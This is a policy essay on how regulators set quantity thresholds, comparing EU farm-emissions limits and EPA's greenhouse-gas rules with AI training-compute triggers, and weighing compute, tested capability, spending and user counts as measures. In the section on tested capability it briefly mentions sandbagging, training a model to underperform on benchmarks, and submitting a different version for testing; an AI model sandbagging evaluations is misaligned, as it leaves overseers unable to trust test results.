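| Broilers | 40,000 | about 21,400 | 40,000 |
| Adult cattle | no limit | 150 | no limit |

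For broilers, the new limit is the old one in different units. For fattening pigs, the new limit of 350 units is near the midpoint (375) between the old limit of 600 and the Commission's proposal of 150. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) gives livestock emissions as the reason for a lower threshold, but that reason would support 250 units as well as 350. Mixed farms have a separate limit. As the European Parliament's summary words it, a farm with 300 units of broilers comes under the directive, but the same farm with a small pen of pigs added does not, a difference that would be hard to justify by ammonia emissions.

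This doesn't make the result bad, because lawmakers had to weigh emissions against the survival of farms, and no calculation could have settled that. But a bargained number is easy to reopen, since it isn't based on a finding that anyone can cite.

The reopening began before the new limits had applied to any farm. The directive came into force in August 2024 and covers 38,500 farms, or 30% of the EU's pig and poultry farms, according to eFeedLink's *New EU livestock rearing emissions directive in force* (2024). In December 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify several environmental laws, including this one. In a letter to the member states' ambassadors, *Omnibus VIII* (2026), Copa-Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, called the coverage of small and medium-sized family farms an unintended consequence and asked that the directive cover only large farms.

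It is hard to describe the European rules as catching farms unintentionally, because negotiators spent more than a year arguing over exactly which farms to include. Congress, by contrast, had never considered the church boilers that ended up in EPA's permit program for refineries. The farm lobby has a better case on the narrower point of how the rules add together animals at separate sites, which may well bring in farms that look small on paper.

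In September 2026, Parliament's agriculture committee voted to withdraw the lower limits before they take effect, according to Topagrar.pl's *Fermy to nie fabryki. AGRI chce wycofać niższe progi emisji przemysłowych* (2026). A committee cannot change the law, so the 2024 limits stand for now. On October 8, the Commission still adopted the operating rules that covered farms must follow, which apply in stages between 2030 and 2032, as The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on farm emissions, targeting major livestock producers by 2032* (2026) reports. The European Environmental Bureau's *Broken promises* objects to the exemptions in those rules and to the continued exclusion of cattle.

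### The four cases side by side

The table counts time from the first official document that treated the limit as a problem.

| Limit | Fault | Who noticed | Who could repair it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 100 or 250 tons a year, for greenhouse gases | Too many | EPA, 2008 | Congress or the courts; EPA's Tailoring Rule failed | 6 years, to the Supreme Court's ruling in 2014 |
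| Farm releases, 100 pounds a day | Too many | EPA, 2007 | Congress; EPA's exemption failed | 10 years under CERCLA; EPCRA rule from 2019, still under appeal |
| Hazardous waste, 1,000 kg a month | Too few | EPA, 1980, then Congress's research office | EPA or Congress; Congress did it | 4 years to the statute, 6 to the rules |
| EU pig and poultry farms, 2,000 pigs or 40,000 birds | Too few | European Commission, 2022 | Parliament and Council together | 2 years to the directive, 8 to 10 until it applies |

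We can't tell from these four cases how often quantity thresholds go wrong. They were documented because somebody sued, lobbied or passed a law, and people have no reason to do those things over a limit that works. EPA has set reportable quantities for several hundred chemicals, and the farm dispute concerned only two of them. The 100-kilogram waste limit has lasted four decades with far less trouble than its predecessor. Dating problems from official documents can also make the government's response look faster than it was, since people outside government may have complained for years before.

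The cases make it hard to treat the greenhouse gas episode as a one-off. The farm dispute repeats its main features on a smaller scale. A regulator set a limit to suit one kind of source, and a very different source turned out to release the same substance. The agency tried to fix the problem by rule and lost in court because the statute's wording plainly did not allow the fix.

Agencies noticed early in all four cases that the thresholds fit poorly, so better monitoring would not have saved much time. More often they lacked the power to change the number, but the waste case suggests that power alone isn't enough. EPA set the 1,000-kilogram limit itself and said it would lower it, but had not done so when Congress stepped in four years later. It made a similar promise in the Tailoring Rule and never lowered those limits. An agency that chose a high number because it was short of staff will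 probably still be short of staff when it is time to lower it. Only the 1986 deadline, with requirements ready to take effect if EPA missed it, demonstrably produced rules on time.

Authorities also learn about the two kinds of error in different ways. Farmers and builders who come under a rule by mistake hire lawyers and write to their representatives. A garage that escapes the rules has no reason to report it, and in 1980 the people living near the town dump were unlikely to know what it contained. The case for a lower limit had to come from a research office with access to the waste figures. An AI developer just below 10^26 operations also has no reason to report that it escapes the rules. In California, the job of noticing such gaps falls largely to the Department of Technology, through its yearly advice to the legislature.

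## Deciding what an AI trigger is for and what it should measure

EPA could call the coverage of church boilers a mistake because Congress had clearly written the permit programs for large plants. It is harder to say when an AI threshold covers or misses a model by mistake, because its supporters disagree about its purpose. Some want regulators to watch the few most advanced models of the day. Others want rules for every model above a fixed level of danger, however old or cheap it is.

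### Two aims that pull the number apart

While a law is new, tracking the frontier and covering a given level of danger pick out much the same models, since only the most advanced ones might be dangerous, but the two aims later require different thresholds. Suppose a regulator starts with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Over the next two years, the largest training runs grow 16-fold, in line with the recent rate of about fourfold a year, and better methods let developers reach any given capability with a quarter of the compute (a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple). The regulator should now raise the threshold to 1.6 × 10^27 to keep tracking the frontier, or lower it to 2.5 × 10^25 to keep covering the same level of danger. Those numbers differ by a factor of 64, and leaving the threshold at 10^26 serves neither aim.

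Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put this choice to EU regulators as an open question in *Training Compute Thresholds*, which they wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They think compute thresholds work best for picking out the top 10 to 20 models, because rising efficiency makes it ever harder to tie a compute figure to a level of capability. They also think an authority that can evaluate only a few models thoroughly should focus on the newest. They recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26.

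Regulators know least about the newest models, which is the best reason to watch the frontier. *Legal Considerations* compares newly developed models to new chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act. EPA keeps a list of chemicals already made in the United States, and manufacturers must clear any other chemical with the agency as new before making it. An AI law could likewise cover the models that regulators don't yet understand and drop each one once they understand it. Some definitions already work roughly this way without mentioning compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks whether a model outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

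A model doesn't become safer when a better one comes out. If last year's model can help an amateur make a pathogen, it can still do so after it drops off the list of covered models, and by then more people may have it. Erben and colleagues answer that society adapts, partly because defenders get better models too, and that regulators have other tools for older models. The argument about adaptation seems plausible for software flaws, which companies can patch, but it is less convincing for pathogens, because a vaccine takes much longer to make than a patch.

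*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommends that lawmakers decide what a threshold is for before choosing one. Existing laws mix the aims of covering the most advanced models and covering models that pose a fixed level of risk. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, but presumes a model has them if its training compute exceeds a fixed number. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, but applies to "frontier" models.

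The same confusion affects the debate over a draft safety bill, written by Anthropic, that was circulating in Congress in October 2026 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that leading models now use about 10^27, a hundred times more. That gap is a strong objection if the bill is meant to monitor frontier models, but it proves little if the bill is meant to cover dangerous ones, because the threshold then depends on whether models near 10^25 can do serious harm.

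Anthropic's draft may separate the two jobs. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which appears to describe the same document, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Compute would then determine which models the government examines, and expected harm would determine which ones it may block.

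### How far the comparison with emissions holds

Sulfur dioxide damages lungs and forests directly, whereas lawmakers count arithmetic operations only because they correlate with capability, which in turn correlates with risk. A plant that gets below 100 tons by burning cleaner fuel has reduced the pollution, as Congress wanted, but a developer that gets below 10^26 operations by using a better algorithm may end up with the same model and the same danger. *Legal Considerations* cites Goodhart's law on this point, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.

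Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think the worry about developers evading a compute threshold is overstated. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, so there is no easy way to evade the threshold. They regard better algorithms as ordinary, gradual progress rather than evasion. That is a fair point about developers' motives, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to cover a fixed level of danger, since better algorithms let a model reach that level while staying below the threshold, whatever the developer intended.

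Training compute is in one respect more like the 100-ton limit than like pollution, because both compute and the limit identify operations big enough to be worth the paperwork. Congress used tons partly to pick out large plants, which could cope with a permit. Bommasani and colleagues compare the Clean Air Act's permit limits to thresholds based on a developer's costs, a group in which they include training compute.

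The 100-ton limit failed for carbon dioxide because a ton of that gas is far less harmful than a ton of the pollutants the limit was written for. A FLOP threshold could fail in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers use vastly different amounts of compute for text, images and other kinds of data, so equal compute doesn't mean equal capability. The clearest example is biology, where a model trained on genetic or protein sequences could be dangerous at a size at which a language model would be useless. This is why President Biden's order gave such models their own, much lower threshold.

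The later laws in the EU, California and New York avoid the problem in another way, by applying their thresholds only to general-purpose or foundation models. A narrow biological model falls outside them at any size. It's as if Congress had limited the 100-ton rule to soot. The unit keeps roughly the same meaning, but somebody has to write another rule for the excluded models. Heim and Koessler accept this gap and expect other regulations to fill it in part.

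Limiting the law to general models doesn't fully solve the problem either, because some are now trained on text, images, sound and video together. A model that used most of its compute on video could pass 10^26 operations and still be less capable in chemistry than a text model that used far less. Operations also differ in value within a single model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise capability as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers in 2024 usually used about 1% of their compute on this stage, so an operation there could be worth hundreds used earlier.

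The two kinds of threshold also fail in different ways. Greenhouse gases entered the permit programs on a known date, through a change in how the law applied that EPA had foreseen, and a ton of carbon dioxide was the same before and after. With AI, a given number of FLOPs produces a more capable model each year, so a threshold goes out of date without any legal event that would prompt a lawsuit or a warning. Heim and Koessler expected this drift to be gradual, but Erben and colleagues think algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

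AI thresholds are safer than the 100-ton limit in one way, because nobody would cross one like 10^25 operations by accident. A church could become a regulated polluter without noticing, by owning a boiler. Erben and colleagues estimate that training a model with 10^25 operations costs roughly $7 million, so a developer who does it has funding and probably legal advice. Over-inclusion could still burden startups and universities, but it wouldn't cover millions of owners who didn't know they were regulated.

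### When the measure itself stops working

In the 1990s and early 2000s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. *Legal Considerations* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration repeatedly raised it to avoid hurting American manufacturers. It adds that the measure eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Raising the limit fixed the problem while the measure worked, but no limit would have fixed it once the measure was obsolete.

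Erben and colleagues describe two ways a training-compute threshold could stop catching capable models. If algorithms improve faster than training runs grow, the Commission could restore coverage by lowering the threshold. But developers might also keep an old base model and improve it with further training that uses little compute. Capability would then rise while total compute hardly changed. A threshold low enough to catch the improved models would also catch many ordinary ones. They wrote that this would make compute thresholds useless, but that they saw no sign of this happening.

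Opinion has since moved against compute. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, uses the compute used in the main training run as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Ansari thinks the link between compute and capability is weakening but still keeps compute as a first screen. Lawmakers can't count on that link to last, so Bommasani and colleagues advise them to provide a way to replace the measure as well as the threshold. The EU's law partly does this, because the Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators. In California and New York, only the legislature can change the measure or the threshold.

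### Training compute

Bommasani and colleagues ask three practical questions about any measure: when someone can know the figure, how easily they can measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. Training compute does well on all three, and Heim and Koessler built the early case for it on these strengths. Developers plan the compute before training starts and can calculate it easily. The companies that rent out the chips can confirm roughly how much a customer used without learning how the model works. Compute also costs money, so a compute threshold mostly leaves small developers alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but notes that people often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

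Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, to identify which models need closer scrutiny. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which safety measures it needed. Regulators could require some precautions from the start, provided they lifted any that the tests showed to be unnecessary.

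Heim later defended compute thresholds for a narrower purpose. The 2024 paper presented them as a way to find models that might be risky. In a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and his co-authors recommend them for finding the most advanced models and advise against using them to track a particular level of capability. They still call compute the best available proxy before release but say that its link with capability has weakened.

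The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in 2024. In Erben and colleagues' summary, she argued that small models increasingly outperform larger ones and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 operations has a clear scientific basis as a threshold. She also argued that compute leaves out data quality and better training techniques, which often drive capability, that fixed numbers go out of date, and that the rules don't specify how to count operations in newer kinds of model. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which are a first filter and don't have to measure risk precisely.

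Erben and colleagues answer each objection, with mixed success. They reply to the point about small models that the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. This works in the EU but not in California or New York, where a model below 10^26 is outside the law. They largely agree with Hooker that the threshold lacks a scientific basis and offer their top-10-to-20 method instead, but that method doesn't justify the number in the Act. In response to the objection about data quality, they say regulators should adjust the threshold as less compute achieves more. Elsewhere in the study, they call lowering it a last resort because a lower number would catch many old models. Their replies are adequate if the aim is to monitor frontier models, but they don't overcome Hooker's main objection if the aim is to cover a fixed level of danger.

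In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) object instead that the EU tries to write laws that don't favor one technology over another, while a limit on training compute treats models differently according to how developers made them. Such a limit may also miss risks from small specialized models and from models that learned by imitating larger ones. The project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

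Training-compute thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses when it answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before replying. The same model does better on many tasks when it gets more computing time for each answer. In an illustration by Ansari, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once takes only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. According to Ansari, the EU's law, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary code attach no duties to this use of compute. The thresholds in California, New York and South Korea also count only training.

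Erben and colleagues deliberately leave out the compute used to run a model, because they see it as a choice made by the model's user, while the threshold is aimed at the developer. That reasoning fits a model that others download and run better than it fits one like o1, which its developer runs for customers. Counting this compute wouldn't be easy, though, because the amount varies from one answer to the next. It might be simpler to have developers test each covered model at the highest setting any user could choose, but this would not include models whose training compute fell below the threshold.

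### Tested capability

A capability trigger, which covers a model because of what it does in tests, removes one of the two steps between the measure and the danger. Better algorithms can't make a rule obsolete if it covers any model that can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended software. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with the American limit on lead in children's products, where laboratories measure the lead directly. They call thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but not yet practical.

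Lead is much easier to test for than an AI model's abilities. A chemist can measure how many parts per million a toy contains, whereas a model's score may change with the wording of a question, as Erben and colleagues explain. A model may also fail a task because the tester didn't find the right way to ask, so a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. Most benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, cover narrow skills. A developer can also train a model to do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging, or submit a different version from the one it releases.

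Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Questions leak into training data, and scores bunch near the top as models improve, until the test no longer separates a strong model from a very strong one. This has already happened to MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects that Erben and colleagues mention as a possible basis for thresholds. They suggest combining a varied set of tests into one score, with standard rules for running them. A regulator would still have to replace the tests regularly and show that a pass on the new set meant the same as a pass on the old one.

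Timing is harder to fix. A capability trigger comes too late for duties during training, such as protecting the model from theft, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that such a trigger would reward developers for not looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Something similar happened when New York City regulated AI in hiring. Employers decided for themselves whether the rule covered them, and few reported that it did.

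These objections are strongest when capability is the only trigger. Developers could not avoid further duties by not testing if the law used an easy measure, such as compute, to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide what else they must do. The timing problem would remain, but developers above the compute threshold could have basic security duties from the first day of training.

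### The developer's size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is only an example. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office, and it doesn't represent government policy.

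Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is that compute thresholds miss some capable models and some dangers. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller model released alongside o1, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A test based on the company's spending would cover both models because OpenAI made them. Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to screen its staff for saboteurs, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to American bank regulation, where products change quickly and many of the rules depend on the size of the institution.

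EPA's experience gives some support to a spending test for AI developers. Step 1 of the Tailoring Rule identified big emitters of greenhouse gases by an old and stable test, whether a plant already needed a permit for other pollutants. A spending test would also be indirect, and it would work as long as the most dangerous models came from the biggest spenders.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, because small companies can build influential and risky models. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek and observe that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI looked small by headcount. A headcount test would also cover huge companies in other industries that were only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid this problem by counting only AI spending, but their trigger would still miss a capable newcomer that spent little. It also needs definitions, because an accountant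 would have to decide whether a chip cluster that trains models by day and serves customers by night counts as research.

California's revenue test only distinguishes among developers already above 10^26, so a rich company whose models all stay below that figure is outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover that company.

### Users and reach

Some harms grow with the number of people who rely on a model. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses use one system, a fault or a successful attack could disrupt many of them at once, even if the model cannot provide information about weapons. The EU applies this idea to large online platforms, which have extra duties once they reach 45 million monthly users there. The AI Act treats having at least 10,000 registered business users as one sign that a model has a high impact. Heim and Koessler suggest combining the number of users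 with training compute to catch the most widely used models.

Reach, meaning the number of users, is a poor test for catastrophic misuse because one user with a pathogen is enough. A company can also use a powerful model internally, with no outside users. Developers learn how many users a model has only after release, and those who publish their models for anyone to download may never know. None of these sources proposes reach as the main trigger for frontier AI laws.

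### Joining two tests with "or" and "and"

Most laws combine measures. Joining two tests with "or" widens coverage because a model has to meet only one of them, while joining them with "and" narrows it. *Legal Considerations* explains that California's SB 1047 used both approaches within a few months.

The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with less if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than that in 2024. This performance test was meant to keep the bill from going out of date as efficiency improved. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, lawmakers replaced the performance test with a cost test. The final version covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million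 at average market prices. The table applies both versions to three invented models.

| Invented model | May 2024: compute or performance | Final version: compute and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 operations, $30 million, performs like a 10^26 model of 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million after prices fall | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $200 million | Covered | Covered |

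The May version suits a trigger meant to cover a fixed level of danger, because its standard stays at its 2024 level while the compute needed to reach it falls. But the standard was hard to apply. By Maldonado's account, no model on the market passed 10^26 operations in 2024, so a developer would have had to compare its plans with a model that nobody could buy or test.

The final version had the opposite tendency. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that compute gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so after five years $100 million would buy about 4.5 times as much. The amount of compute that brought a developer under the law would have risen automatically, which fits the aim of watching the frontier. But it would have risen only as fast as compute got cheaper, and training runs have grown much faster than that.

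*Legal Considerations* reports that training with more than 10^26 operations already cost over $100 million in 2024, so the cost test excluded no models at first. Erben and colleagues estimate $7 million for 10^25 operations, which suggests a figure closer to $70 million for 10^26. If so, the test would have excluded some models from the start. Such disagreement is a weakness of cost as a measure. Developers also differ over whether to include salaries and failed experiments, which is why SB 1047 counted only the market price of computing.

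The final bill let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. If the cost threshold had come to decide which models were covered, lowering the compute threshold would not have brought in any model that cost less than $100 million.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

The table pairs each purpose with the measure that fits it best and a second test that covers its main weakness.

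| Purpose | Main measure | Main weakness | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the most advanced models | Training compute, raised as the largest runs grow | Misses capability gained from compute spent in use | "Or" designation by a regulator |
| Cover every model above a fixed level of danger | Tested capability | Comes after training, and tests wear out | A low compute threshold that decides who must test |
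| Catch dangerous specialist models, such as biological ones | Training compute, with a separate low number for each type of data | Hard to say which type a mixed model belongs to | "Or" tested capability in that field |
| Control risks in how a company works, such as theft and sabotage | Yearly spending on AI development | Misses small developers with strong models | "Or" training compute |
| Limit harm from wide dependence on one model | Number of users | Unknown before release, and often unknown for downloadable models | "Or" use in critical services |
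| Spare small firms | Cost or revenue floor | Lets out a cheap but dangerous model, or a well-funded firm with few sales | "And" with the main trigger, for the heavier duties only |

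## Choosing the number

Once lawmakers know what a trigger is for and what it measures, they can choose the number by listing the sources the rule might catch, trying several limits, and comparing what each would cover and cost. EPA did this in 2009 for its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. An AI regulator can copy much of the method, but it has worse data and no good equivalent of "share of emissions covered".

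### How EPA settled on 25,000 tons

Congress required the program in a spending law of December 2007, which told EPA to make companies across the economy report their greenhouse gas emissions above a threshold the agency considered appropriate. EPA could not choose the threshold for the permit programs because the statute fixed the tonnage.

In its impact analysis, EPA compared four thresholds, measured in metric tons of CO2e a year. The table gives the combined first-year costs to companies and government, in 2006 dollars. The emissions column gives the gases that sites release themselves, as a share of the national total.

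| Limit | Facilities reporting | Share of US emissions | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tons | 54,229 | 55.6% | $398 million |
| 10,000 tons | 16,718 | 54.7% | $160 million |
| 25,000 tons | 10,152 | 54.3% | $132 million |
| 100,000 tons | 6,269 | 53.0% | $88 million |

Lowering the limit from 100,000 tons to 1,000 would have brought in almost nine times as many facilities but only 2.6 percentage points more of the country's emissions. To decide how low to set the limit, EPA divided the extra cost of each lower limit by the extra tons it would add to the reports. At a limit of 25,000 tons, reporting cost an average of about 3 cents a ton. Lowering the limit to 10,000 would have added 34 million tons at about 83 cents each, and lowering it to 1,000 would have added 99 million at about $2.70 each.

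The cost per ton that counted against the low limits also favors a higher one. Moving up to 100,000 tons would have saved about 49 cents for every ton that dropped out of the reports. EPA explained in the final rule that it rejected this limit because it wanted the data to design and compare future climate policies, and at 100,000 tons only part of some large industries would have reported. The 25,000-ton limit also matched or exceeded those in most state programs, and using a single limit for most industries let EPA compare them fairly.

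EPA combined the limit with other rules. Facilities in some industries, such as cement, had to report whatever their size. Fuel suppliers had to report the emissions their customers would cause by burning the fuel. This brought the program's coverage to about 85% of national emissions without reports from the many small sites that burn the fuel.

A limit also imposes costs on those below it, because they have to check whether they are covered. EPA estimated that about 30,000 facilities would have to calculate their emissions and that about 10,100 of them would be covered. At a limit of 1,000 tons, the exempt facilities would have spent $69 million on checking, more than half of what the whole program cost at 25,000 tons.

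EPA also considered the permit programs' limits of 100 and 250 tons and rejected them, partly because it couldn't count the sites reliably. It roughly estimated that 350,000 facilities emitted more than 100 tons. A year later, it forecast that 6.1 million would fall under the permit programs, which count potential emissions. The second figure is about 17 times the first, so a regulator can badly misjudge how many sites a threshold covers if it counts them before deciding which emissions to include.

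In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for nearly every industry in the program and to suspend it until 2034 for most of the oil and gas sector. EPA objected to collecting the data at all, not to the 25,000-ton threshold in particular. The program was originally meant to supply data for future climate rules, but that purpose had largely disappeared by February 2026, when EPA repealed the endangerment finding.

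### How many models lie above each limit

An AI regulator can fill in the first column of EPA's table, but only roughly. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, listed 33 publicly announced models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It estimated that two of them exceeded 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at about 1.5 × 10^26, a figure it labels speculative. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced roughly two models a month above 10^25 during 2024.

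These counts are uncertain because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI has numerical estimates for only 25 of the 33 models, and it inferred some of those from the models' test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also named 22 other models that it thought were probably below 10^25 but couldn't rule out. The true count in mid-2025 could therefore have been from about 30 to 55.

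Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will be trained with more than 10^26 operations. The researchers estimated the largest training run of each future year from trends in hardware spending, computing speed per dollar, and run length. They assumed that other developers' runs would be spread out below the largest much as they have been since 2010. They then estimated how many notable models developers would train each year and counted those above 10^26. If past trends continued, about 10 notable models would have passed 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is about 10 if investment levels off and about 80 if it booms.

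In a separate 2025 forecast, the 90% confidence intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. In both forecasts, the count grows faster every year. The largest runs grow about 4.6-fold a year in Epoch AI's median case, so a dozen developers can afford a run that only the richest laboratory could afford two or three years earlier.

A limit that moves with the largest training run would catch a steadier number of models than a fixed one. The forecast to 2028 found that a limit at one-tenth of the largest run to date would catch 14 to 16 new models a year. In Epoch AI's median case, about 11 a year would reach such a limit by 2030. But the number is steady only on average, because the limit depends on a single run. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, one-tenth of Grok-3's compute is 4.6 × 10^25, and six models with compute estimates reach that figure. If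 xAI had never trained Grok-3, the limit would have been 1.5 × 10^25, and 18 models would have reached it.

So far, the largest runs seem to have grown more slowly than forecast. With growth of 4.6-fold a year, a successor to Grok-3 would have passed 10^27 within about six months, in the summer of 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI researcher says a run of 10^27 would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 and needed many of them to answer users and run experiments. Laboratories may have preferred to use their chips for that work rather than for larger runs.

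The largest known models may not be the largest that exist, though. EconoTimes put leading models at about 10^27 in December 2026, and a company that has trained a model that large has little reason to announce it. Slower growth at the top doesn't settle how many models have passed 10^26, since smaller developers can catch up while the leaders pause. The forecast of 30 by the start of 2027 may be right or too high, and outsiders can't easily tell.

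### What the regulator can handle

EPA expected its reporting program to cost the government about $17 million a year whichever threshold it chose, because receiving another electronic report costs an agency little. Evaluating an AI model, however, takes skilled people, so the number of models covered largely determines how well a regulator can do its job.

The European Commission's AI Office has few such people. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Uuk (2026) relays a later New York Times figure of about 40 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. That is roughly one person for each model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which has grown since. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming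 test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

The ratio overstates the problem a little, because much of the work is per company. Twelve developers trained the 33 models, and an official who has read a company's safety framework once doesn't have to start again for its next model. But the staff must test each new model for dangerous abilities.

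Erben and colleagues think the number should depend on the aim of the law, the cost to developers and the regulator's capacity. Partly because of the regulator's capacity, they advise covering the top 10 to 20 models and raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They think 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

The two parts of that advice are consistent only briefly. In mid-2025, a limit of 10^26 would have covered two models with compute estimates, well short of 10. In Epoch AI's median projection, the count reaches 10 by 2026 and about 30 a year later, so it stays in the target range for perhaps half a year. Erben and colleagues know this and recommend regular reviews. A legislature that copied the number without the reviews would have a limit that is too high at first and soon too low.

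### The case for a low number

A regulator that sets the threshold by comparing the number of covered models with its staff is treating every unneeded filing as a loss. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe would accept more unneeded filings, which the regulator can throw away, to avoid missing a model that makes an irreversible attack possible.

Suppose a filing costs a developer $100,000 and is meant to prevent $1 billion in damage, the amount in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The filing is worth its cost if it has better than a one in 10,000 chance of preventing that damage. An outside audit costing $5 million would need better than a one in 200 chance. A lighter duty is justified by a smaller chance of preventing harm, so its threshold can be lower.

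EPA's own choices fit this reasoning. Within about eight months, it set a threshold of 25,000 metric tons for filing a yearly report and, in the Tailoring Rule, 100,000 tons for needing a permit. Reporting cost about $13,000 per covered facility in the first year, including the government's share. A permit cost owners and officials far more, so EPA required permits from fewer plants.

Applying this calculation to AI raises two problems. First, the relevant chance is that the filing prevents the harm, which is much smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous. A filing that nobody reads prevents nothing, and a small staff reads less carefully as filings increase. Second, EconoTimes reports that David Sacks objects to the proposed federal limit of 10^25 because a low number could protect the leading companies from competition. He argues that rules bring fixed costs, which large laboratories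 absorb more easily than small developers.

Neither problem rules out a low threshold for a light duty. A short notice giving the developer's name, the compute used and a contact person takes little work to prepare, and an official could check it in minutes. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that requires risk assessments and audits for every model above 10^25, which is roughly what the EU has done. I expect that requiring a notice at one threshold and heavier duties at a higher one would satisfy more critics on both sides than any single threshold could.

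### A worked example: a limit for about fifteen models

A legislature in mid-2025 that wanted its AI law to cover the fifteen or so largest training runs could start from Epoch AI's list. The list has numerical estimates of training compute for 25 models, given here in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| Above 10 | Grok-3 (46), Claude Opus 4 (15) |
| 4 to 10 | GPT-4.5 (6.4), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0), Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0) |
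| 2 to 4 | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8), GPT-4o (3.8), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), GLM-4-Plus (3.6), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4), Grok-2 (3.0), Doubao-pro (2.5), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), GPT-4 (2.1), Mistral Large 2 (2.1) |
| 1 to 2 | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8), Claude 3 Opus (1.6), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6), GLM-4 (1.2), Aramco Metabrain (1.1), Mistral Large (1.1), Pangu Ultra (1.1), Inflection-2 (1.0), Inflection-2.5 (1.0) |

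The fifteenth and sixteenth models from the top tie at 2.1 × 10^25, so no limit covers exactly fifteen. The staff choose the round figure of 2 × 10^25, which covers sixteen. They then test limits of half and double that figure.

| Limit | Models with estimates | Companies | Models if all eight without estimates also qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 12 | 33 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 6 | 5 | 14 |

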